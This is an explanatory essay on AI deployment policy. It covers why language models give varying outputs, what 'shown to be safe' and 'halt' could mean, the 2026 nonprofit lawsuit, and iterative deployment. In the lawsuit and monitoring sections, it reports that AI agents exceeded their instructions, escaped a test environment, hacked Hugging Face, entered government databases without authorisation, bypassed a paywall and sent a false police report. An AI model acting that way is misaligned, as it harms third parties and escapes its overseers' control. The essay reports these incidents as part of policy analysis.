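# Should AI firms halt deployment until their non-deterministic systems are shown to be safe, or fund continued research?

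## Non-deterministic AI systems and what showing them safe could mean

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one fragment at a time. Engineers call it non-deterministic because it can answer the same request differently each time. The most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, behave this way in ordinary use, and nobody can list in advance everything they will do. Some people conclude that firms should halt deployment, that is, stop making models available to the public, until someone has shown them to be safe. Others reply that nobody can currently show this, and that money should go into studying the models while people continue to use them. A third group favours conditional release, which allows a firm to release each model once it meets a standard of evidence set beforehand. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faced this choice in September 2026,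 when it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra that "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

"Halt until they are safe" is closer to a dozen proposals than one, because people mean several things by "safe" and several things by "halt". The word "non-deterministic" is also confusing, because it covers largely unrelated features of these systems. This section starts with how the systems work, which clears up some of the confusion.

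### How a language model picks its words

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary is fixed and usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, walk through what happens at each step. The model takes in all the text so far and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

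$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5 the division doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0. The exponentials are now 54.60, 7.39 and 1, and the favourite pulls away:

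| Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The software then draws a number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a draw below 0.67 selects the first token, a draw between 0.67 and 0.91 selects the second, and anything higher selects the third. A draw of 0.80 would therefore give the second token at temperature 1 and the first token at temperature 0.5. The software adds the selected token to the text and starts again with new scores. Those scores depend on the tokens already selected, so a single different token early on can change the rest of the answer.

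The draw comes from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. Hydari and Iqbal point out that sampling alone therefore does not make a system unrepeatable, although the word "random" tends to suggest otherwise. Two copies of a model with the same weights (the numbers the model learned in training) will write the same answer, token for token, if they are given the same text and seed and do exactly the same arithmetic.

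Lowering the temperature makes unlikely tokens rarer, which helps if the harmful continuation is one of them but makes harm more likely if that continuation has the highest score. Customers also cannot always change the temperature. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature that a user sets. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5 models*, quotes an error message according to which only the default value of 1 is allowed.

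### Why answers vary even at temperature zero

The formula doesn't work at T = 0, since that would mean dividing by zero. Software that offers this setting instead always picks the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding. Even though this removes the random draw, the same question often gets different answers in practice.

Non-determinism in these systems starts with rounding. Computers hold most numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits, and round after every addition. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 essay by Horace He and colleagues, gives a simple example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it returns 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but if it does the subtraction first, it returns 0.1. In another demonstration from the essay, a program added eight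 numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 shuffled orders and produced 102 different totals.

The order of addition therefore matters, and it can change from one run to the next. Thinking Machines Lab rejects many engineers' explanation for this in language models, which is that the many cores of the graphics processors (GPUs) running them finish at unpredictable moments. A GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication a thousand times gives the same result down to the last bit.

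The cause is batching, in which a server processes many users' requests together. The batch grows and shrinks with traffic, and GPU software splits up the sums in whichever way is fastest for that size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four numbers, a, b, c and d. When the batch is small, the software splits the work between two processors and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch is large enough to keep both processors busy, one of them adds all four numbers in sequence. The results can differ in the last digits. This is usually harmless, but when two tokens have almost the same score, it can change which one is chosen, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is.

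Thinking Machines Lab gave Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the team replaced the routines causing the variation with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

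That repair slows the system down. On a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab's test job took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 with the repaired version after some tuning. Within weeks, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, then tested such a mode on a shared server. With eleven requests running, the server produced 931 tokens a second. When one of them needed a repeatable answer, all eleven had to take the slower path, and output fell to 415. The researchers suspect that this is why operators mostly keep deterministic modes for debugging.

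The slowdown from making outputs repeatable is shrinking, though. Zhao and colleagues pad every batch to the same size during the token-by-token stage and process each prompt by itself, so the fast standard routines always add numbers in the same order. Their system handled between 15% and 324% more work than batch-invariant serving, and its outputs were identical in their tests.

Batching is only one source of variation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the GPUs can change answers significantly. It finds the effect most pronounced in models that write out long chains of reasoning, where small early differences can grow. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that answers can differ even when a server handles requests strictly one at a time, with no interference from other traffic, because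 servers save time by reusing stored work from earlier requests.

The most thorough treatment so far is *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026). It defines a whole system as deterministic if, with a fixed model and set-up, the same prompt and starting sampler state always produce scores that match bit for bit, whatever else the server is doing. The team tested the deterministic modes of two popular serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. Most configurations passed on one small model. On another, Google's Gemma 3 4B, all four configurations showed mismatches in every category of test, and one matched in only 193 of 296 comparisons across batch sizes. The team's own system matched in all 5,488 of its comparisons, on seven models, and has a machine-checked proof of repeatability that rests on stated assumptions about the compiler and hardware.

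Variation between runs is therefore an engineering problem with a known solution and known drawbacks. Firms could remove most of it, but that would not show that a model is safe. As Qin and colleagues point out, their definition requires only that the system give the same output again, and a system can satisfy it while being consistently wrong.

### Randomness, unpredictability and opacity

People who worry about non-deterministic AI are usually concerned about more than randomness, where the same input can give different outputs. They also worry that systems are unpredictable and opaque. A system is unpredictable if nobody can say what it will do with a new input without trying it, and opaque if nobody can explain from its inner workings why it did what it did.

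Randomness, unpredictability and opacity don't always occur together. A roulette wheel is random, but its odds are so well known that casinos build a business on them. A cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short string of digits, follows a public recipe and always returns the same string for the same file, yet no one can predict the string for a new file without running the function. Pharmacologists didn't work out how aspirin acts until 1971, but doctors had by then given it to patients for some seventy years and could predict its effects quite well.

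Language models have all three properties, for different reasons. The randomness comes from sampling and from the server, and engineers can largely switch it off. The unpredictability comes from the number of possible inputs. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 different sequences of just twenty tokens, and real prompts run to thousands. The models are opaque because training produces them by adjusting billions of numbers, without a programmer writing the rules, and researchers can so far explain only parts of what those numbers do together. Researchers can inspect every multiplication, but this does not explain why the model refused one request and granted another.

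Randomness matters little to the total amount of harm, as a hypothetical comparison shows. Over a million varied prompts, a random model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a dangerous answer to any prompt would give about 100 dangerous answers. A perfectly repeatable model that always gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 10,000, and never to the rest, would also give about 100.

Testers need to try each prompt only once on the repeatable model, and they can replay any failure exactly, which makes the fault easier to find. But an attacker who discovers a bad prompt can also trigger the failure every time. With the random model, both the attacker and the testers would have to keep trying.

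People who object to deployment because AI systems are non-deterministic usually fear surprises in new situations, which even a perfectly repeatable model could produce. The common reply that the temperature can be set to zero therefore addresses randomness but not their main concern. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (September 2026), Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said that testing cannot reveal everything a model might do in a situation it has not encountered before.

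### What agents add

Firms increasingly sell models as agents, which are models that run in a loop. The model writes text, ordinary software reads that text as an instruction, a tool carries it out, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. The tools might search the web, edit files, query a database or send money.

A single token can matter more when an AI system takes actions than in a chat, where an unlikely token often changes only the wording. Hydari and Iqbal describe an imaginary customer-service agent choosing its next action. At temperature 1, the probabilities are 64% for looking up the order, 20% for passing the case to a human, 14% for asking a question and 2% for denying the request. About one customer in fifty would therefore get a refusal that most others in the same position would not get. Similarly, a database query for "active" accounts differs by only a few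 tokens from one for "active" and "pending" accounts, but the two can lead to quite different decisions.

Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to fail. If an agent had a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a serious mistake at each step, independent of the other steps, it would complete a thousand-step task without one about 37% of the time. Real mistakes are not independent. An agent may notice an error and repair it, or build on it for hours, so the figure only illustrates how quickly small risks add up.

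An agent's surroundings also vary between runs because web pages change, databases update and connections time out. Even a model that Qin and colleagues would certify as deterministic could therefore receive different inputs and act differently from one run to the next. Hydari and Iqbal conclude that reproducing an agent's behaviour requires recording or freezing its surroundings too.

Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science at City St George's, University of London, told the Science Media Centre that testing AI agents one by one cannot always predict how they will behave together, and that the size of the group alone can change the outcome. He cited the coordinated activity of OpenAI agents against Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a sign that the concern is no longer only theoretical. If he is right, even good evidence about a single model is incomplete evidence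 about a thousand copies working on the same network.

### Four meanings of "shown to be safe"

Taken literally, "shown to be safe" means it is certain that no input, in any circumstances, will ever lead the system to cause serious harm. Testing cannot establish this, because there are more short prompts than atoms in the observable universe, so it would take a mathematical proof. Qin and colleagues could prove that their system is repeatable on every run because "repeatable" has an exact meaning that a machine can check by comparing strings of bits. Nobody has an equally exact definition of serious harm, and the same paragraph of chemistry may help one reader pass an exam and another poison someone. Regulators do not require this kind of certainty for aircraft or medicines.

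A statistical bound is a weaker standard. It states, with a given level of confidence, that a particular kind of harmful behaviour occurs less often than a set rate, such as once in a million requests. Randomness doesn't prevent testers from establishing such a bound, but the bound holds only for requests like the ones in the test.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Industries such as nuclear power and railways have long used them. A reader has some reason to trust a safety case when people outside the project have reviewed it and tried to find flaws in it. The argument can rely on more than the model's own behaviour, including limits on its access, monitoring, and a way to stop it. Barez called for such safeguards, and for oversight that does not depend on the company's voluntary process. A model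 might have a good safety case as a coding assistant on a sealed computer and a very poor one as an agent with a customer's bank password. Someone still has to judge how safe is safe enough.

The weakest meaning is that the developer knows of no problem it considers serious enough to stop a release. Baronchelli had something like this in mind when he compared AI firms to carmakers, since nobody would debate whether to sell a car whose maker knows that the brakes sometimes fail. This standard is hard to dispute as a minimum, but it is weak evidence of safety because a firm that runs no tests has no known problems either. Its value depends on how hard people looked for problems and whether they wanted to find any.

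The choice among these meanings determines who bears the burden of proof, that is, who must produce the evidence and who loses if there is none. If safety means certainty and the burden is on the firm, no frontier model can be released to the public. If safety means the absence of known problems, the burden falls on outsiders, and a product stays on the market until someone shows that it has caused harm.

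### Three meanings of "halt"

A firm could stop only new releases. Its current products would stay on sale, with their faults, and it could still train stronger models and deploy them internally, for use by its own staff and systems. This form of halt would affect customers least, but it would do nothing about harm from models already in use and little about what a powerful model might do inside the company.

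A firm could instead withdraw existing products. Only this version of a halt deals with harm that today's models are doing to the public. It is also the version that would immediately disrupt the work of everyone who depends on those products.

A firm could instead stop further training. Customers would keep the systems they already have, while the firm would be limiting gains in capability, including those that outsiders never see. People who call for a halt often mean a halt to training, even when they speak of deployment.

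A company can halt in one sense and not in another. In late September 2026 OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models, after disclosing that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. The following week, Beaumont reports, it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Wheatley (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price* that it released a new model, GPT-6.1 Sol, one day later. A reader who saw only the headlines could have concluded, with evidence, either that the company had halted or that it had not. Meanwhile, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling for an industry slowdown, which differs from a halt because it slows the growth of capability without stopping it.

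Combining four meanings of "safe" with three of "halt" gives twelve proposals, ranging from the uncontroversial to the drastic. OpenAI applied one of them, "release nothing new that has a known serious problem", to itself in September, and Baronchelli found it peculiar that anyone would debate it. "Train nothing further until safety is certain" would amount to a permanent ban unless someone finds a way to prove safety, which nobody can yet define. Two people who both want to "release nothing new until it has a reviewed safety case" may disagree about whether to call that a halt or conditional release.

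## The case for halting deployment until safety is shown

The argument for a halt is that an advanced AI system could cause severe or irreversible harm, and its maker cannot currently show that it won't. Anyone who imposes a risk on other people has to show that the risk is acceptable, so the maker should delay deployment until it has done so. This argument doesn't depend on a catastrophe being likely, so people who disagree widely about the odds can all support a halt.

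In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that tens of thousands of people signed that year. It asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. GPT-4 would have stayed on sale. Labs and outside experts would use the time to agree on protocols that made systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In April the institute added a policy brief, *Policymaking in the Pause*, which proposed that governments require outside audits, establish liability for harm caused by AI and put more money into safety research. The leading labs carried on training, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company that summer.

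On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued five leading AI developers, including the AI arm of Musk's SpaceX, to stop them from building anything more capable than they already had. The filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), relies on all three premises of this argument.

### How severe the harm could be

To support the first premise, the plaintiffs mostly quote the developers. Sam Altman said in 2015 that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, last year put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%. Musk has spoken of "civilization destruction", and Google DeepMind researchers have written about harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". The plaintiffs also cite Anthropic's share-offering document of November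 2026, in which the company warns investors that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the entire insurance industry to insure.

Some of these quotations are much better evidence than others. Altman was speaking years before OpenAI had a product to sell. Amodei's figure is a personal estimate that covers all very bad outcomes, not only extinction. The warning to investors is more useful because a company can face legal claims for misleading them, although that threat also encourages companies to list even unlikely risks.

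One objection is that chief executives' warnings are not evidence of an actual danger. Executives can be sincere but wrong, and a firm may benefit from describing its product as powerful enough to end the world. In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, the commentator Hetzscholdt (2026) says the evidence that AI systems get around safety controls is credible but calls the claims about existential threats speculative.

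Supporters of a halt often concede that the risk is uncertain. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, accepts that nobody knows whether advanced models will take control. In *Stop!* (Ralston, 2026) he argues that this uncertainty is itself a reason to stop, and compares humans facing superior machines to chimpanzees facing humans. Humans don't worry about a chimpanzee takeover, and chimpanzees cannot reverse human dominance. The comparison explains why a loss of control might be permanent, but it doesn't help estimate how likely one is. The argument therefore needs to show that disaster is more than merely possible, since one can imagine a path to disaster for almost any technology.

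Other alleged harms are much less speculative. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes a suit in which Florida accuses OpenAI of harming children through ChatGPT, by giving information to school shooters and guidance on self-harm. Eight other states allege that ChatGPT has coached users, including teenagers, to hurt themselves or others. Any resulting deaths are irreversible, even if they don't threaten civilisation. Concern about these harms is a reason to withdraw ChatGPT, which is already on sale. The executives were mostly warning about systems that nobody has built yet, which is a reason to stop training ChatGPT's successors.

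### What the makers cannot show

The nonprofits call frontier systems "black boxes" and write that developers have no reliable way to control them. They cite incidents from 2026, beginning with the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July. According to the complaint, agents from several developers also tried to hack a university's digital library in New Mexico, entered an Australian government healthcare database without authorisation, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia. None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe, and the last was minor, but they make it harder for a developer to claim that its agents reliably stay within their instructions.

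Hetzscholdt objects that the plaintiffs treat incomplete understanding as a lack of control. He points out that nobody can predict aircraft, medicines or financial markets with certainty, but people use them anyway because they can limit and monitor the risks. His logic seems right, since a night watchman can keep a factory secure without understanding the chemistry inside it.

The plaintiffs respond that OpenAI's monitoring failed, because the company did not discover the July attack until days after it happened. The California Attorney General's own suit, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, after ignoring or missing earlier signs that its agents had escaped the test environment. It also alleges that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably" and that the company knew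 this.

But California's account also creates a difficulty for the nonprofits. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a flawed test environment and a lack of proper oversight. If that is correct, OpenAI failed to take available precautions, and the natural remedy is to require them. The nonprofits need to establish the stronger claim that no available precautions would be adequate for more capable systems. One badly supervised experiment doesn't establish that, though a long run of such failures at several companies would make it more believable.

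A halt to public deployment alone would not have stopped the July experiment, because those agents were running on experimental models inside OpenAI. California alleges in its complaint that the company puts safeguards on the models it releases to the public and deliberately removes them while training and experimenting.

### Who has to prove what

If nobody can show whether a system is safe or dangerous, the side with the burden of proof loses. In an ordinary lawsuit, the person suing has that burden. Supporters of a halt want to put it on the developer instead.

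Environmental campaigners made the same demand long before AI firms faced it. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity rather than the public. The usual reasons for doing so apply quite well to AI. The developer knows most about the system and makes money from it, while much of the risk falls on people who never agreed to bear it. The signatories of the 2023 letter took the phrase "beyond a reasonable doubt" from criminal trials, where the prosecution must meet that standard to protect the accused, and used it to protect the public from the product.

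Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, applied a similar principle when he testified to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. He said that systems already on sale should be withdrawn, but only after they broke set rules, for instance by helping terrorists to build biological weapons. He told the senators that the difficulty of preventing such behaviour was no excuse for developers. He expected that researchers would eventually develop provably safe forms of AI, which governments could then make compulsory.

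The best-known objection to rules of this kind comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle condemns every option, because inaction has risks too. If a delayed model would have helped to find a new drug, some patients die because of the delay, yet nobody required advocates of a halt to show that it wouldn't cause such deaths.

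Supporters can answer by limiting the rule to harms that money cannot put right. Societies let firms take many risks without prior proof of safety because injured people can sue afterwards, and the prospect of paying makes firms careful. This arrangement fails when the damage is more than the firm and its insurers could pay. Anthropic's warning about insurance therefore supports the third premise more than the first. If Anthropic is right that insurers may be unable to underwrite the worst case, lawsuits cannot be relied on to compensate victims or keep firms careful, and there is a good reason to ask for evidence of safety beforehand.

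The nonprofits overstate their case when they write that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable" or regulate that development itself. American law already lets some industries sell products without the government first approving them as safe, as makers of dietary supplements do with most of theirs. Legislators decide product by product who bears the burden of proof, so the nonprofits need to show why AI belongs with the strictly regulated products.

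### Brakes that sometimes fail

Baronchelli's comparison with a carmaker whose brakes sometimes fail depends heavily on what "sometimes" means, although it is attractive because the answer seems obvious. Every carmaker sells cars whose brakes will sometimes fail, because no mechanical part is perfect. US law therefore asks whether a defect poses an unreasonable risk to safety, which depends on how often it occurs and what happens when it does. Engineers can answer both questions for brakes, and they have a specification to work from because regulations state the distance within which a car must stop from a given speed. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses and no agreed equivalent of a stopping distance.

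Car law is also less strict than the comparison suggests. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own new models meet federal standards, and no agency has to approve them before sale. The regulator can test cars later and order a recall. In Europe, an authority must approve each type of car before it is sold. A call to regulate AI "like cars" could therefore mean either system, and neither requires proof that a car will never kill anyone.

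A firm that runs a model on its own servers can also withdraw it from every customer within minutes, whereas a carmaker issuing a recall has to persuade thousands of owners to visit a garage. This weakens the case for waiting, at least where harm would build up slowly enough for someone to notice. Withdrawal doesn't protect against harm that happens all at once, and a firm can't withdraw a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

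Both sides can find some support in the history of cars. American firms sold them for more than half a century before Congress passed the first comprehensive federal safety law in 1966. The country continued to function during that time, but a great many people died on its roads. Ralph Nader, the campaigner who did most to bring about that law, later founded Public Citizen, which is now one of the four nonprofits suing the AI developers.

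### What waiting would achieve

Even if all three premises are true, a firm should delay its product only if the delay helps. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed a similar choice, whether to develop a natural area that nobody could later restore. They found that irreversibility is an extra reason to delay when waiting may bring new information.

A simplified version shows what the argument needs. Let b be the benefit of using a system for one year, L the loss if it causes a catastrophe, and p the chance that it would. Let q be the chance that a year of study would reveal the danger if it exists, in which case the firm would cancel the release. Waiting one year costs b and avoids an expected loss of q × p × L, so it is worthwhile when

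$$q \, p \, L > b$$

A halt only delays the risk unless people learn something about the system's safety in the meantime. Suppose a year of deployment brings 1 unit of benefit, a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, and the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 200. The expected harm from releasing the system is then 5. If a year of study has an even chance of exposing the danger, waiting avoids an expected harm of 2.5 and forgoes a benefit of 1, so it is worthwhile. If study has only a one-in-ten chance, waiting avoids an expected harm of 0.5, which is less than the benefit forgone.

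Supporters might reply that a firm which has learned nothing should keep waiting. But on these numbers, never releasing the system avoids a one-time expected loss of 5 and gives up benefits of 1 every year, so after five years it does more harm than good. Someone who thinks extinction is vastly worse than 1,000 years of lost benefits will get a different answer. But if L is large enough, any chance of disaster above zero justifies waiting for ever, and the argument again applies to almost every technology that could conceivably cause a disaster.

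Nobody knows p, so the argument again depends on who has the burden of proof. People who want to wait hold that the developer must show that p is much smaller than 1 in 200, and that they don't have to show it is that high.

### The lawsuit of 12 November 2026

Four nonprofits (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. The full title of Public Citizen's announcement, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (Public Citizen, 2026), emphasizes bioweapons and cyberattacks, while the complaint describes harms up to the death of everyone on the planet.

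California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Plaintiffs can use it to enforce other laws, because a practice that breaks another law counts as unlawful. Here the nonprofits argue that the developers are creating a public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that endangers the health or property of a whole community. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful. Two are letting AI systems improve themselves and building AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. The other three are deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control.

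A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property, so this case about human extinction includes a claim about the nonprofits' resources. Swenson reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) that they say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from AI. California's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that such a diversion can meet the loss requirement. Private plaintiffs can't collect damages under this law, and the nonprofits are asking for an injunction, a court order to stop.

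According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the order would bar the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than their most capable ones on the day of filing. It would also bar them from using AI systems to autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable systems. Swenson summarises the first restriction as a stop to "new AI models", but the order would apparently allow a new model that was cheaper and no more capable. It would apparently also allow every product now on sale, including any whose agents took part in the incidents the plaintiffs describe. A judge would have to decide what "more capable" means when one model is better at writing software and another is better at biology.

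The executives' warnings are useful to the nonprofits in court. The nonprofits believe developers should have to prove safety, but as plaintiffs they have to prove their own case first, and a company cannot easily dismiss a danger that its chief executive has described in public. EconoTimes quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, as saying that executives admit they "cannot reliably control" the technology while they continue to develop it.

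Winning the order will still be difficult. As Hetzscholdt points out, evidence that AI poses serious risks does not establish that the law lets a court suspend a whole category of technological development. Many of the quoted warnings are predictions, but the judge must find that the companies' current conduct is unlawful. The defendants could also point to voluntary commitments, such as the White House accord that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September. It asks for outside safety checks, though EconoTimes notes that it sets no mandatory timeline and no sanctions.

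Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond. As of 13 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling, and no defendant had filed a response.

### Whether such a halt would ever end

Most supporters of a halt are not asking for certainty that AI systems are safe, and they disagree about what should stop. Critics often object that such certainty is impossible, so "until safety is shown" means "for ever". This objection is decisive only against supporters who do demand certainty.

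In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories ranged from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist. They called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". On a much smaller scale, a Hawaii resident describes in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* how he asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company demonstrates the safety measures it has called for.

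| Who | What would stop | What would end the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2023 letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months, used to write protocols that make systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt |
| Signatories of the 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in |
| Ralston | Work on self-improving AI and general superintelligence | Clear evidence of safety |
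| The four nonprofits | Systems more capable than those of 12 November 2026, and AI-run research into them | A later decision by the court |
| Florida | Development of new OpenAI models | Outside oversight |
| Eight other states | Self-improving OpenAI models | OpenAI's ability to ensure that they are aligned with human values |
| Hawaii resident | OpenAI's products in Hawaii | Demonstrated safety measures |

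Only the Hawaii suit would immediately take existing products away from the public. Ralston suggests spreading today's models more widely while stopping work on the dangerous ones. He would also let work continue on specialised systems such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Florida's request, which was still pending in mid-November, is close to conditional release.

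The eight states come closest to demanding certainty, because a company that must "ensure" something has little room for doubt. As EconoTimes describes it, the nonprofits' order includes no safety test, but a California court can change or lift an injunction if the facts have changed substantially. In practice, the developers would have to return to court with evidence, which would shift the burden of proof to them, as the plaintiffs wanted from the start.

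Russell described the 2025 statement, which he signed, as a request for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. That description fits the first condition, scientific consensus on safety, although a few stubborn dissenters could delay a consensus for a long time. The second condition, public support, has little to do with safety. If every expert agreed that a superintelligent system was safe but the public still didn't want it, the ban would remain.

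A few people accept an indefinite halt, so they would not see it as an objection that the demand amounts to a very long ban. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused to sign the 2023 letter because he thought it asked for too little, and called in *Time* magazine for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that humans will never be able to control superintelligence and so should never build it.

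The more moderate supporters have more reason to worry about it. Ralston asks only for clear evidence, but he writes that "we are nowhere close to that mark" and gives no date for reaching it. He says a pause would provide time to find out whether general capabilities can advance safely, and under what conditions, but it could turn out that they can't advance safely at all.

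## The case for continued deployment with funded research

Ralston's pause would give people time to find out whether AI can advance safely. People who want to keep frontier models in use and spend much more on research argue that this work also requires paid researchers and capable systems for them to study, and that an order to stop deployment provides neither. They add that nobody has ever proved a complex technology safe before people used it, and that engineers made such technologies safer by studying why they failed.

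Early American steamboats are a good example, partly because their history doesn't wholly favor continued deployment. Their boilers kept exploding, and engineers disagreed about the cause. In 1830 the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia began a series of experiments, funded partly by the US Treasury, while the boats stayed in service. The historian John Burke describes in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966) how the institute's committee ruled out popular theories and proposed a law in 1836. Congress passed a weak law in 1838 but no effective one until 1852, so passengers waited sixteen years after the research for the protection it had made possible.

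*AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, likens a pause on AI today to a pause on electricity in 1880. Nobody could have written a good electrical safety code then, because engineers learned what to put in one from years of fires and electrocutions. The analogy is a fair reply to anyone who demands certainty, but a weaker one to someone who asks for ordinary evidence, since regulators test medicines and airliners before the public uses them. Accidents with older technologies, such as boiler explosions, were also small enough that the survivors could learn from them and build safer designs.

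On this view, AI lacks a science. A structural engineer can calculate the load an unbuilt bridge will bear, but nobody can make a similar calculation for next year's AI model. Janků, Reddel and colleagues write in *We have no science of safe AI*, a report for the International Center for Future Generations, that AI safety still consists largely of fixing known faults, without the theory that would predict new ones. They want governments to fund work on that theory because they doubt the industry will.

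### Learning through gradual release

OpenAI calls its version of this approach iterative deployment. In 2019 it initially held back GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains why the company later changed its mind. It had expected powerful AI to arrive in a single jump, so the only way to practice for it was to treat weak systems with extreme caution. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, which would mean that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

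The firm releases a model, watches how people use and misuse it, turns the failures into new tests and safeguards, and applies them to the next model. Users find faults quickly. Janků and colleagues note that people got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, although OpenAI had tested it beforehand. A much smaller group of users can also find faults. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a new model exposed failures the company's tests had missed, and that the company paused access while it dealt with them.

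Continued deployment with funded research works best when each model is only slightly more capable than the last and its failures do little harm. Suppose researchers need six months to understand a model's failures and build safeguards against them. A firm that releases a model every year can apply the lessons to the next one, but a firm that releases one every two months will have released three more before that work is finished. OpenAI itself calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

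The company also accepts that a model's risks could outweigh its benefits. It might then limit the model to trusted users, or keep the model internal and release only what it produces, such as a new tool. Iterative deployment then begins to resemble conditional release, except that the company decides when the conditions apply.

### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favour continued deployment for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will spread through society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They want governments to focus on resilience, the ability to keep working after a shock. They reject what they call nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for instance by requiring licences to build it.

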